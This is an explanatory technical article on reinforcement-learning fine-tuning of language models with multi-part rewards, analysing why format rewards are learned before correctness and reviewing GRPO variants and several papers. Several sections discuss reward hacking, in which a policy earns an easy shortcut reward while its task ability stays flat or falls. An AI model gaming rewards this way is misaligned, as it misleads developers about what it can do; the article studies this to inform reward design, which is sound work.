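# Shortcut rewards learned before the intended task in fine-tuning

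## How a model is fine-tuned on a reward with several parts

In reinforcement learning fine-tuning, developers have a language model attempt a task many times, give each attempt a score (the reward), and adjust the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. The reward often has several parts. For example, a model training on mathematics may receive a reward for the right answer and an extra reward for using a prescribed format. The model usually learns the easy parts first. Sometimes it then learns the hard part, but sometimes it stops at the easy part or gets worse at the task. Most of the evidence comes from open models with roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which are small by current standards.

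A prompt might ask for 17 × 6, with the result on a last line that begins with "Answer:". The possible outputs fall into four types.

| Output | Correctness reward | Format reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy and right: working, then "Answer: 102" | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Tidy and wrong: working, then "Answer: 108" | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Untidy and right: "That makes 102." | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Untidy and wrong: "Roughly 110." | 0 | 0 | 0 |

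The correctness reward, which many papers call the accuracy reward, is given only for the right number. The format reward is given for the required last line, even if the number on it is wrong. Each is a reward component, and a weighted sum of components is an additive reward. Under this additive reward, a wrong answer with the required last line receives the same total reward as a correct answer without it.

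### Sample, score, update

The model being trained is called the policy, and it assigns a probability to every possible output. In each round, the training program draws a batch of prompts, samples several complete outputs for each (the rollouts), scores them, and changes the policy's parameters to make the higher-scoring rollouts more probable. The next round samples from the updated policy. The program never gives the policy a correct solution, so the policy can learn only from outputs it happens to produce.

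Much of the work on shortcut rewards uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, PPO, trains a second model to estimate how much reward to expect, and GRPO saves that expense by comparing each rollout with the others for the same prompt. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

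where std is the standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely, a negative one less likely. The four totals above have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.71, so the tidy right answer gets +1.41, the untidy wrong one −1.41, and the two in between get zero. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the group gives the policy no push at all.

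When an output is scored only at the end, as in these examples, GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in that output. The update therefore can't single out the last line for earning the format reward, or the multiplication for being wrong. Training needs many rollouts to distinguish habits that go with high scores from those that merely happened to be present.

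Two mechanisms limit how far the policy moves. Clipping limits how much it can gain from a large change in a single update. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty discourages the model's output probabilities from moving away from those of a frozen reference copy, usually the model as it stood before training. If x is the reference's probability for a token divided by the current policy's, the penalty on that token is β(x − ln x − 1), where β is a coefficient. It is zero when the two probabilities agree and positive otherwise. If the policy has doubled a token's probability, x is 0.5 and the penalty is about 0.19β. *DeepSeekMath* set β at 0.04, which makes this penalty less than 0.01, while advantages are typically around 1. The penalty is therefore small at first and grows as the policy moves further from the reference. It is the same for drifting toward neat wrong answers as for drifting equally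 far toward right ones.

Many runs omit the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. In *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) surveyed attempts to reproduce that reasoning model and found several projects that had dropped the penalty and still got strong results. One of them, Skywork-OR1, tested the penalty on a 7-billion-parameter model and found that it kept the policy so close to the reference that progress stalled. Two other projects kept the penalty and their models also improved substantially, so its value seems to depend on the set-up.

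### The extractor

The table gives "That makes 102" a correctness reward, which is possible only if some code, called the extractor, finds 102 in the sentence and recognises it as the final answer. A lenient extractor might take the last number in the output, while a strict one accepts only what follows "Answer:" and returns nothing if that line is missing. With a strict extractor, the untidy right answer earns no correctness reward, and its total falls from 1 to 0.

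Here are the advantages for the same four outputs under three ways of scoring them:

| Output | Correctness only, lenient extractor | Correctness plus format, lenient | Correctness plus format, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy and right | +1.00 | +1.41 | +1.51 |
| Tidy and wrong | −1.00 | 0.00 | +0.30 |
| Untidy and right | +1.00 | 0.00 | −0.90 |
| Untidy and wrong | −1.00 | −1.41 | −0.90 |

In the last column, training makes the wrong answer more likely and a right answer less likely, even though the code has no mistakes. A response gets the format reward for including the line, and the extractor also makes the line a requirement for the correctness reward, so the format affects the total reward twice.

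Strict extraction is an ordinary design choice. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026), which trains models to choose actions in an environment, treats a response without a valid tagged action as containing no action, so the response gets no content reward and also receives a format penalty. Other designers write the dependence on format into the reward formula. *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) multiplies a search agent's answer score by a format score of 0 or 1. This is a gated reward, in which one component contributes only to the extent that another is satisfied.

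### Why designers pay for format at all

The most obvious reason for a format reward is that the extractor needs answers in a predictable place so that thousands of outputs per hour can be checked automatically. Any software that later uses the model needs this too. A second reason is that correct answers can be very rare at the start of training. Zhang and colleagues describe the rewards in this kind of training as highly sparse in practice. During a cold start, when the policy almost never earns the correctness reward, a format reward still gives the rollouts different scores.

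It is unclear whether the popular format reward helps. According to Zhang and colleagues, the Open-Reasoner-Zero project found that models with a well-designed prompt quickly learned the desired format from correctness rewards alone. They also report that the project's format reward reached its maximum within about 60 training steps, and that no rigorous ablation (a comparison with the component taken out) had shown format rewards to be effective.

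### DeepSeek-R1's reward

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, January 2025) did much to popularize the format reward. It describes the model that all those projects were trying to reproduce. The first version, R1-Zero, was trained from a 671-billion-parameter base model using only reinforcement learning. It was prompted to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another.

The reward had two components, both computed by fixed rules:

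Reward = Reward_accuracy + Reward_format

For math problems, the model had to give its final answer in a specified form, such as inside a box, and a program gave it 1 if the answer matched the reference and 0 if it didn't. For programming problems, a compiler ran the code against test cases. The format component rewarded the model for putting its reasoning inside the designated tags. The paper's reason for this is that tagged reasoning is easier to read and analyze later. According to the current version of the paper, the two components enter the reward "with the same weight".

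The paper's introduction describes the reward signal as based solely on the correctness of final predictions, so a summary written from the introduction would omit the format reward described in that passage.

Each training step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts each. The KL coefficient was 0.001, and the team replaced the reference copy with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty limited only how far the policy moved from the most recent copy. The peer-reviewed version of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

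So an equal-weight additive reward can work very well. But R1-Zero had an advantage that small models often lack, since it could already solve some of the problems. If every training question had the 15.6% success rate of that first AIME score, a group of 16 rollouts would contain at least one right answer about 93% of the time. At a success rate of one in a thousand, that drops below 2%. R1-Zero's success says little about what the same reward does to a model in a true cold start. (The paper itself uses "cold start" in another sense, for a few thousand worked examples on which the team fine-tuned the later R1 model before its reinforcement learning.)

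### Shortcut rewards and three outcomes

A shortcut reward is a component that the policy can earn without doing the intended task and that is easier to earn than the task's own reward. The format reward for 17 × 6 is an example, since "Answer: 5" earns it in full. Some rewards unrelated to format are also shortcuts. *GRASP* (2026), which trains a model to search documents before answering, includes a reward for using the tool that opens a paragraph. A policy can earn this reward even if it answers every question wrongly. To limit this risk, *GRASP* caps the total of all such auxiliary rewards at 1.0, the same as the maximum for the answer.

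Whether a reward component is a shortcut depends on what the designer wants. Zhang and colleagues describe RL-Poet, a project that trained a 350-million-parameter model to write verse using only format rewards for avoiding repetition, keeping lines to a set length, and writing four-line stanzas. These rewards measure most of what a well-formed quatrain requires, but they are a shortcut if the designer wants a good poem.

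Three things can happen once a policy has found the easy component, and they are easy to confuse on a chart of total reward.

A model may still learn the intended task after it learns an easier part of the reward. In Open-Reasoner-Zero, the format reward reached its maximum after about 60 steps. Learning the format first did no visible harm in this case, as the 32-billion-parameter model solved 48.1% of AIME 2024 after 1,100 training steps and a final stage on harder problems.

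The policy may never learn the intended task. It can learn to write "Answer:" every time while the number after it is right no more often than before. Total reward still climbs and levels off as it would in a successful run, so someone has to plot the two components separately to see the failure.

Task ability may also fall. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a later training stage in which part of the reward came from a second model that judged helpfulness. When that model was used, the reward rose but performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, declined. The case shows that reward and ability can move in opposite directions, but it doesn't show that rewarding tags or boxes would have this effect, because the component at fault was a learned judge rather than a format check. DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps.

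Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. A policy does this when it earns the easy component while its ability at the task stays flat or declines, but not when it learns the format on the way to learning the task.

To tell these outcomes apart, an evaluator needs a measure of correctness that doesn't depend on format. If a strict extractor is used to grade answers, a policy that has only changed "That makes 102" to "Answer: 102" appears to have learned multiplication.

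### A wrong maximum and a stalled path

A reward can fail because it gives the highest score to the wrong behaviour, or because the policy never learns the right behaviour even though that behaviour would score highest.

The additive reward for 17 × 6 is highest when the answer is both correct and well formatted. This holds even if format earns 10 points and correctness earns 1, because a correct, well-formatted answer scores 11 and a wrong but well-formatted one scores 10. In general, if a single output can satisfy every component at once, it gets the highest reward under any set of positive weights.

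Training can still stall before the policy reaches the maximum reward. Suppose the policy has learned to format the last line but can't yet multiply, so all four rollouts are correctly formatted but have wrong answers. Each scores 1, one point short of the maximum. Because the scores are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy doesn't change. One correct answer, even a lucky one, would make the scores differ. Larger groups, easier prompts or some prior training in arithmetic would make a correct answer more likely, so they might get training moving again without any change to the reward.

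None of that fixes a reward whose maximum is wrong. Without the correctness component, "Answer: 108" in the example ties with "Answer: 102" for the highest reward. With a judge that rates polished errors above plain correct answers, the error scores higher. Longer training then makes matters worse, because the policy gets better at producing what is rewarded.

Components that conflict are harder to classify. *DeepSeek-R1* describes an extra reward for keeping the reasoning in one language, which the team added after R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, the reward kept the language consistent and mathematics results stayed about the same, but coding results fell slightly. DeepSeek accepted this loss to make the output more readable. If consistency and coding skill really do conflict, no policy can get full marks on both, and the weights determine how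 much of one to give up for the other.

Even when a reward gives its highest score to the intended answer, training can still make other correct answers less likely. In the strict column of the second table, the tidy right answer has the highest score, but the untidy right answer gets −0.90, so the update makes all of its tokens less likely, including the correct 102.

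## Why the easy part of a reward is learned first

Suppose a policy is being trained to multiply, and at the start 30% of its outputs include the required "Answer:" line and 1% give the right product. Training can strengthen a behavior only if some outputs show it and others don't. The outputs will often differ in whether they include the line but rarely in whether the product is right, so most of the training signal concerns the line. The policy therefore learns the format first, even if the designer cares much more about the product.

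### A toy model with two switches

The simplest way to see the ordering is to treat format and correctness as two independent switches. This is a toy model: no language model has one parameter for tidy last lines and another for arithmetic. Each switch has a single parameter θ, and the policy turns the switch on with probability

p = sigmoid(θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

A switch earns a reward of w when it is on, so the expected reward is w·p. The gradient of this expected reward, the rate at which it rises with θ, is w·p(1−p), and training moves θ at that rate.

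The factor p(1−p) is half the probability that two randomly chosen rollouts differ in whether they earn the reward. For format, with p = 0.3, 42% of pairs differ, compared with about 2% for correctness, with p = 0.01. If both rewards have a weight of 1, the gradients are 0.21 for format and 0.0099 for correctness, so format initially moves about 21 times as fast as correctness.

To find how long each switch takes, turn the rate upside down. A small step in θ takes 1/(w·p(1−p)) units of time, which equals (e^θ + 2 + e^(−θ))/w. Integrating gives

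time = [2θ + e^θ − e^(−θ)] / w

where the bracket means its value at the end minus its value at the start. At p = 0.5, θ is 0 and the bracketed expression is 0. Format starts at θ = −0.85, where the expression is −3.6, so it reaches one half after 3.6 units. Correctness starts at θ = −4.60, where it is −108.2, so it needs about 108 units. The unit depends on the learning rate and has no meaning of its own, but the ratio of 30 does.

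| Time | Right format | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 1.0% |
| 3.6 | 50% | 1.0% |
| 17 | 90% | 1.2% |
| 50 | 98% | 1.9% |
| 95 | 99% | 10% |
| 108 | 99% | 50% |
| 121 | 99% | 90% |

In the toy model, correctness takes 95 units to rise from 1% to 10% and only about 27 more to reach 90%. A developer who stopped the run at 50 units would see near-perfect format and almost no right answers, and might conclude that the policy would learn only the format reward, even though it was still slowly learning to answer correctly.

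Giving correctness four times the weight cuts its time from 108 to 27 units, but that is still more than seven times as long as format takes. The two would take equally long only at a weight of about 30. Raising the starting success rate from 1% to 5%, perhaps with easier prompts, cuts the time to about 25 units without changing the weight. The time for a rare behaviour is roughly 1/p, where p is its starting success rate, so a policy that starts with one right answer in a thousand would need about 1,000 units.

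Experiments with a length limit show a similar pattern. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained small reasoning models on competition mathematics, with one reward for the right answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model earned almost the full length reward within about 100 of the 500 training steps. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO and kept the correctness weight at 1, lowering the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME by less than half a percentage point. That share clearly rose only when the length weight was 0.25.

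The toy model offers an explanation. Halving the weight of an easy component doubles its learning time, but that time is short to begin with, so the component is still learned well before the run ends. However, the experiment wasn't a cold start, because the 7-billion-parameter model already solved 55% of the AIME problems before this training. The two rewards also competed, since a shorter answer leaves less room for reasoning, whereas the switches in the toy model don't interfere with each other.

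### How many groups contain a signal

The gradient in the toy is an average over endless samples. GRPO has to work with small groups, and a group teaches the policy nothing about a component on which all its rollouts agree. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the probability of such agreement for a component that each of G rollouts satisfies with probability p:

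p^G + (1−p)^G

With eight rollouts per group, about 94% of groups contain a difference in format and about 8% contain a difference in correctness. Groups of 64 would raise the correctness figure to 47% but require eight times as many rollouts.

Real problem sets also produce many groups without a signal. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to 215,608 mathematics problems for which an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a recorded success rate over 64 attempts. At eight rollouts per problem, 44% of the groups would be all correct or all wrong. For 11% of the problems, the model had succeeded on every attempt or on none, and if those rates held, no group size would produce a signal.

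With a format reward, a group of answers can produce an update even when none of them is right, but that update trains only the format. In about 87% of groups in the toy example, the answers differ in format but not in correctness.

When there is only one reward, GRPO's division by the standard deviation partly makes up for the rarity of successes. Bay and Yearick show that, for a single 0-or-1 reward in large groups, the push on θ is √(p(1−p)) with the division and p(1−p) without it, where p is the success rate. The square root shrinks more slowly as successes become rare. They simulated 6,000 one-parameter problems with groups of eight, and the hardest quarter reached an average success rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it.

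That benefit is lost when a designer adds the components before dividing. Format and correctness then share one divisor, so in large groups the gradient for format is still 21 times the gradient for correctness. *MO-GRPO* (2025) describes the result as a bias toward reward functions with high variance. In the toy example, with weights of 1, the variances are 0.21 for format and 0.0099 for correctness, equal to their gradients.

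*MO-GRPO* and *GDPO* both address this by normalizing each reward component separately. In very large groups, this would cut format's initial lead over correctness from 21-fold to 4.6-fold. With eight rollouts per group, however, Bay and Yearick's exact formula gives pushes of about 0.41 for format and 0.026 for correctness. That is still a 16-fold lead, because most groups contain no right answer and so have no differences in correctness to normalize.

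### When the format weight cancels

A designer who worries about the format reward may give it a small weight, such as 0.1. In a group with no right answer, GRPO removes that weight. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, write the additive reward with explicit weights. For two components it is

R_i = w_c·c_i + w_f·f_i

Here c_i is 1 if rollout i is correct and 0 otherwise, and f_i is 1 if its format is correct and 0 otherwise. The advantage is computed from R_i as usual, except that 0.0001 is added to the standard deviation to prevent division by zero. If every c_i is 0, the reward is w_f·f_i. Then w_f multiplies both a rollout's distance from the mean and the standard deviation that divides it, so w_f cancels except for the effect of the added 0.0001.

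If eight rollouts are all wrong but three include the required line, a format weight of 1 gives a mean reward of 0.375 and a standard deviation of 0.484. The three formatted rollouts then get an advantage of +1.29 and the others −0.77. At a weight of 0.1, the mean is 0.0375 and the standard deviation 0.0484, so the advantages are almost the same. The small constant added to the standard deviation changes them by only 0.2%, and it would halve them only if the weight were lowered to about 0.0002. *Group Entropy-Controlled Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that rescaling or shifting a two-valued reward leaves the normalized advantage unchanged.

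The table compares this group with one in which a single formatted rollout is also right. The correctness weight is 1 throughout.

| Rollouts | Divided, format weight 1 | Divided, format weight 0.1 | Undivided, format weight 1 | Undivided, format weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No right answer in the group** | | | | |
| 3 formatted, wrong | +1.29 | +1.29 | +0.63 | +0.06 |
| 5 unformatted, wrong | −0.77 | −0.77 | −0.38 | −0.04 |
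| **One right answer in the group** | | | | |
| 1 formatted, right | +2.12 | +2.63 | +1.50 | +0.94 |
| 2 formatted, wrong | +0.71 | −0.18 | +0.50 | −0.06 |
| 5 unformatted, wrong | −0.71 | −0.46 | −0.50 | −0.16 |

The weight matters when a group has one right answer. Lowering it from 1 to 0.1 then changes the advantage of the two formatted wrong answers from clearly positive to slightly negative. But in the toy example, 92% of groups have no right answer at the start, and in those groups a weight of 0.1 has the same effect as a weight of 1. The weight also cancels if all eight answers are right, although this is less of a concern by then.

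The undivided columns show what happens in Dr. GRPO, which Liu, Chen and colleagues introduced for a different reason in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025). They found that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra influence to questions the policy almost always or almost never gets right, so they removed that step, along with a division by output length. Without the division by standard deviation, a format weight of 0.1 makes the format-only push ten times weaker. In the toy model, this raises the time for format to reach one half from 3.6 to 36, which is still sooner than correctness, at 108.

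Dropping the division can also cause problems. Liu, Dong and colleagues tried it on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that they were training to call software tools. Correctness improved, but 0% of the model's test outputs followed the required format, compared with 76% under ordinary GRPO. They attribute this to unstable training. The difference in reward size may also have contributed, since the correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1. Format rewards aren't always easy to earn, and before training this model had followed the format in fewer than 5% of its outputs.

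The same loss of scale appears outside format rewards. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) studies language models that recommend items and are rewarded according to how many of about 40 people named an item. If only one list in a group contains a named item, GRPO gives that list the same advantage whether one person named the item or all 40 did. One 3-billion-parameter model diverged under this reward. A 2-billion-parameter model trained normally once the researchers controlled output length, so the paper treats the 40-fold distortion as a worst case.

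The cancelling can't explain all of the trouble with weights. *GDPO* normalizes each component before applying the weights, so a low length weight still reduces the length signal relative to correctness signals from other groups in the batch. But Liu, Dong and colleagues found that moderate cuts in the length weight had little effect even with this method. The difference in learning speed therefore remains even when the weight isn't cancelled.

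### Answers that take several steps

A real solution is a chain of choices, rather than the single switch in the toy, and the correctness reward arrives only at the end. In *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026) studied which of those choices such a reward strengthens. In their theoretical model, the policy already has a fixed set of skills, called tasks, and at each step it picks one to write the next token. A checker accepts or rejects the final output.

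For each task at each step they define a task-advantage ratio:

ρ = P(accepted, if the policy picks the task) / P(accepted, if it picks another)

They prove that training on accepted outputs makes the choice more likely when ρ is above 1 and less likely when it is below 1. The expected change in the score from which the model computes the task's probability is proportional to

P(picked, given acceptance) × (1 − P(picked)) × (1 − 1/ρ)

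The last factor determines the direction of the push. In the toy model, the reward never comes without the correctness switch, so ρ is infinite for that switch and the push on it is always upward. In a chain, the push on a correct step can be downward.

Barzilai and colleagues give a small example. The prompt is the digit 1 or 2, with equal probability, and the policy adds two more digits. The checker accepts 1-1-1, 2-1-1 and 1-2-2. Writing 1 twice therefore always succeeds, while writing 2 twice succeeds only when the prompt was 1. Suppose the policy writes 1 with probability p at each step. If its first digit is 1, it succeeds with probability p. If its first digit is 2, it succeeds with probability (1−p)/2, since it must write another 2 and the prompt must have been 1. The ratio for writing 1 first is

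ρ = 2p / (1−p)

which is above 1 only if p is above 1/3. With very large batches, a policy that starts above 1/3 ends up succeeding every time, and one that starts below it settles at 50%.

In the two-switch model, correctness always rises, however slowly, so this kind of failure doesn't occur. Here the policy gets stuck in a behavior that is rewarded half the time, and longer training only strengthens that behavior. A behavior that sometimes passes the check is enough to cause this, even without a separate format reward.

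The ratio also affects how quickly a policy learns a long chain. If a wrong step still leaves a 50% chance of reaching an accepted answer, the ratio for the right step is at least 2, and the number of training rounds grows with the square of the chain's length. A parity problem is at the other extreme. The policy must find which of d inputs, each +1 or −1, to multiply together. One wrong choice leaves the result with only a 50% chance of being correct, so a right choice helps only if all the others are right. If the policy starts with random choices, the ratio exceeds 1 by only 1/2^(d−1), or about two in a million for 20 inputs.

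Barzilai and colleagues expect language-model reasoning to be closer to the favourable case, because models often recover from mistakes. They leave open whether anyone can measure the ratio in a real model. Their training rule also hides much of the computation a cold start requires, because it resamples each prompt until the checker accepts an output. At a 1% success rate, that would take 100 attempts on average.

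### What the model already knows

The toy example assumes starting points of 30% and 1%. In practice, these come from earlier training, which may have made the model familiar with tags and boxed answers but left it unreliable at mathematics. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied how such a head start affects reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), meaning rewards that a program can check, in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*. They use "primacy bias" to mean a model's tendency to rely on what it learned early, so that it improves most on problems it already handles well.

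The first experiment used an image classifier, whose earlier training could be controlled. The classifier was trained on handwritten digits, some much rarer than others, and then fine-tuned with GRPO. The more uneven the digit counts were in the first stage, the longer the classifier took to learn the rare digits during fine-tuning. A second experiment fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics problems sorted by how often it solved them. The easy problems produced clear gains, but the hard ones produced few, even when the model trained only on them.

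These experiments compare easy problems with hard ones under a single correctness reward, not format with correctness, so they support the order of learning in the toy example only by analogy. They give more direct evidence about the role of starting probabilities, since skills the model rarely showed at the start were slow to improve.

Nguyen and colleagues also measured how far fine-tuning had changed several public models. They approximated each model by extending a straight line from its starting parameters, then compared the approximation's output probabilities with the model's. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them was between 0.04 and 0.13 for four models trained by reinforcement learning, and about 13 and 18 for two models fine-tuned on worked examples. The models differed in their data and starting points, so this isn't a clean comparison of training methods. But it gives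 some support to the assumption of Barzilai and colleagues that reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a model uses skills it already has.

That limit isn't absolute. When Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on hard problems for longer, it solved more of the problems that its starting version had never solved. The straight-line approximation also began to fail, and the model could no longer solve some easier problems.

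Related effects have older names in supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples. Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to fit simple patterns before complex ones, and sometimes to rely on the simple ones alone. Gradient starvation is one way this can happen. Once a simple feature lets the network label most examples correctly, the network's errors shrink, and so does the gradient it needs to learn other features.

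An additive reward differs from gradient starvation in that earning the format point leaves the correctness point fully available. GRPO does mildly weaken the signal for correctness while rollouts differ in format, but that signal gets stronger once they all have the required format. In the table above, the single right answer gets +2.12 when only three of the eight rollouts have the format. If all eight had it, the right answer would get +2.65, because format would no longer add to the standard deviation.

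### Where the toy breaks down

The toy model's main simplification is that its two switches have separate parameters. In a language model, an update that favours one kind of last line also changes parameters that the model uses for reasoning. This may improve reasoning, if the format leads the model to work through the problem, or it may harm it. In the runs by Liu, Dong and colleagues, correctness fell during the first 100 steps while the length reward rose. Correctness cannot fall in the toy model, so it explains why the easy part is learned first but not why ability at the task sometimes declines.

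Even before training, a model's measured correctness can depend on the format it is asked to use. Liu, Chen and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, without any reinforcement learning, on 500 problems. It scored 69.0% when given only the question and 0.0% with the DeepSeek-R1 prompt, which uses reasoning and answer tags. The scores don't show how much of the drop came from worse mathematics and how much from answers the grader couldn't read, but in either case the starting success rate depended on the prompt.

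The toy example also assumes a lenient extractor. A strict one would reject the 70% of outputs that lack the required line, lowering the initial rate of rewarded answers from 1% to 0.3%. The share of groups of eight containing a rewarded answer would fall from 8% to about 2.4%. As the policy learns the format, the rate of rewarded answers rises back toward 1%, so learning the easy part first removes an obstacle to learning the hard part.

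## Three answer formats of rising difficulty

Sanyal, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Optimization Prefers The Path of Least Resistance*, studied the order of learning in real language models by rewarding answer formats of different complexity. They conclude that policies learn the simplest rewarded format first, even when a more complex one earns a higher reward, and they call this a fundamental law governing current models. Their five experiments support part of that claim, but some of the results follow from how they built the rewards.

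They trained open models with up to 12 billion parameters, including Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 7B and Google's Gemma-3 4B, on reasoning tasks whose answers a program can check. They used three algorithms: GRPO, a variant called DAPO that lets unlikely tokens gain more probability in a single update, and REINFORCE++. They sampled one rollout per prompt for REINFORCE++ and five for the other two. Every run used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

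A typical run took 7.5 GPU-hours and the whole project took about 200, enough for about 27 runs. These had to cover five experiments and several models and algorithms, which left little room to repeat runs and measure how much results vary by chance.

### A reward that accepts two formats

In the first experiment, a rollout could earn the format reward either by putting its reasoning in one pair of tags and its answer in another, or by using the answer tags alone. A separate correctness reward required the right answer in a box.

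| Output | Correctness reward | Format reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted format, right answer | +3 | +3 | +6 |
| Accepted format, wrong answer | −5 | +3 | −2 |
| Other format, right answer | +3 | −4 | −1 |
| Other format, wrong answer | −5 | −4 | −9 |

Getting the format right adds 7 points and getting the answer right adds 8, so the format matters almost as much as the answer.

In every run, the policy ended up using only the answer tags. Sanyal and colleagues compared these policies with a baseline that earned the format reward only for reasoning followed by an answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Qwen-2.5 7B scored 92.4% with the strict baseline and 85.5% with the flexible reward, so its error rate nearly doubled. Some models, including Gemma-3 4B, did not lose accuracy in this way.

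The paper's sample outputs show that some of the reasoning moved into the answer tags, although the paper describes these policies as discarding explicit reasoning. On a problem asking for the angle that a chord makes at the centre of a circle, the baseline does its working inside the reasoning tags and correctly gets 124.806 degrees. The policy with the flexible reward starts its working inside the answer tags and gets 65.427 degrees. In another sample, about four boys buying a boat, the same policy gives only a wrong number, with no working.

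The policy also scores 85.5%, which it almost certainly could not do without working through most of the problems, whatever tags it uses. *ARM* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) trained a model from the same Qwen family, also with 7 billion parameters, that can answer with or without working on request. Without working, it used about 11 tokens per answer and solved 22.9% of GSM8K.

Even so, the flexible reward didn't lead to the highest-scoring behaviour. If the training questions were like GSM8K, a policy with the baseline's accuracy would average about 5.4 points under this reward, and the answer-only policy about 4.8. If the reasoning tags also caused the difference in accuracy, using them would earn about half a point more per rollout. In that case, the intended behaviour would have scored highest, but training moved the policy away from it.

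The comparison can't establish that cause, because the two policies also had different instructions. Under the baseline prompt, the model had to think first and then answer. Under the flexible prompt, it could choose to think if it wasn't comfortable answering. This wording makes a direct answer the default, although Sanyal and colleagues regard it as neutral. Since the prompt and the reward changed together, either could have contributed to the loss of the tags and the drop in accuracy.

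### Nested formats with equal pay

The next experiment used three formats, each of which includes the requirements of the one before:

- The easy format needs a boxed answer anywhere in the output.
- The medium format needs the boxed answer to be inside answer tags.
- The hard format needs the output to begin with tagged reasoning and end with the tagged, boxed answer.

The three formats carried equal rewards, and an output in the hard format received all three. The reward for the easy format usually neared its maximum within 200 to 300 steps. The medium format's reward then rose sharply, and the hard format's reward rose last. Sanyal and colleagues found this order across several models and algorithms and call it a law of sequential optimization.

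Part of that order is guaranteed, because every output in the hard format also fits the medium and easy formats. With equal rewards, the easy format's curve can therefore never be below the other two. All three curves would rise together if a policy went straight from unformatted answers to the hard format, but they couldn't rise in the opposite order.

The gaps between the curves are informative because the design didn't force them. For a few hundred steps, the policies boxed most of their answers but seldom put them in the required tags. The prompt made this likely, though, because it instructed the model to box its final response and presented the tags as optional. The easy format therefore had both a simpler structure and a direct instruction in its favor, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

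The policies also later learned the harder formats. Sanyal and colleagues call the training process myopic because it doesn't go directly to the output that satisfies all three requirements. But learning the box first did no visible harm, either here or in the Open-Reasoner-Zero project.

### Four times the pay for the hard format

Sanyal and colleagues then tried to reverse the order by giving 1 point for the easy format, 2 for the medium and 4 for the hard one. The policies still learned the easy format first. They made little progress on the medium and hard formats for about 150 to 200 steps, then improved on both almost together.

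The extra reward is smaller than it looks. The paper's formulas also give −4 for each format that an output misses, and these penalties affect training because GRPO responds to differences between rewards.

| Format | Reward if met | Reward if missed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | +1 | −4 | 5 |
| Medium | +2 | −4 | 6 |
| Hard | +4 | −4 | 8 |

With these penalties, meeting the hard requirement is worth only 1.6 times as much as meeting the easy one. The appendix also describes the total as the sum of the rewards for the formats an output satisfies. If training ignored the penalties, the ratio really was four. Even a ratio of four would probably be too small, since the two-switch model needed a weight of about 30 to learn a 1% behaviour as fast as a 30% one.

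The higher reward did have some effect. Use of the medium format rose clearly before use of the hard one when the rewards were equal, but at almost the same time when they were unequal. The order of learning therefore depends partly on the rewards, which is hard to reconcile with a law that fixes that order.

The paper contradicts itself about whether the policies learned the hard format. Its introduction says they never did, and its abstract says the collapse to a simpler format persists even at four times the reward, but its results section describes the hard format as rising late. The evidence favours a delay over a failure to learn. The caption to the plots says only that the policies "initially" ignored the hard format's reward, and the reward axis for the GRPO run extends to +3, although the easy and medium formats can't earn more than +1 and +2. This isn't proof, because an axis can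 extend beyond its data.

### Formats that exclude one another

In a nested design, a model might learn the easy format first simply because it is a component of the others. To rule this out, Sanyal and colleagues rewrote the three formats so that an output could match only one of them, and again rewarded each equally. Every run converged on the easy format, and the rewards for the other two stayed at their negative starting values.

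All three formats earn the same reward, so a policy that always uses the easy format gets as much format reward as one that always uses the hard format. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves more generally that, without a KL penalty or similar term, any mixture of fully rewarded outputs is equally good. The experiment can therefore show which of several equally rewarded options training arrives at, but it can't show that a policy will give up reward for simplicity.

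Training can settle on one option without any preference for simple formats. In a basic model of the choice, each format has a score from which the policy computes its probability, and training changes that score at the rate

p_i × (r_i − r̄)

where p_i is the format's current probability, r_i is its reward and r̄ is the policy's average reward. With equal rewards, the push on each format is proportional to how often the policy already uses it. Suppose that 30% of outputs start in the easy format, 5% in the medium, 1% in the hard and the rest in none of them. By the time 99% of outputs match some format, about 97% are in the easy format, 1.4% in the medium and 0.25% in the hard. If the easy and hard formats swapped starting points, the hard format would win by the same margin.

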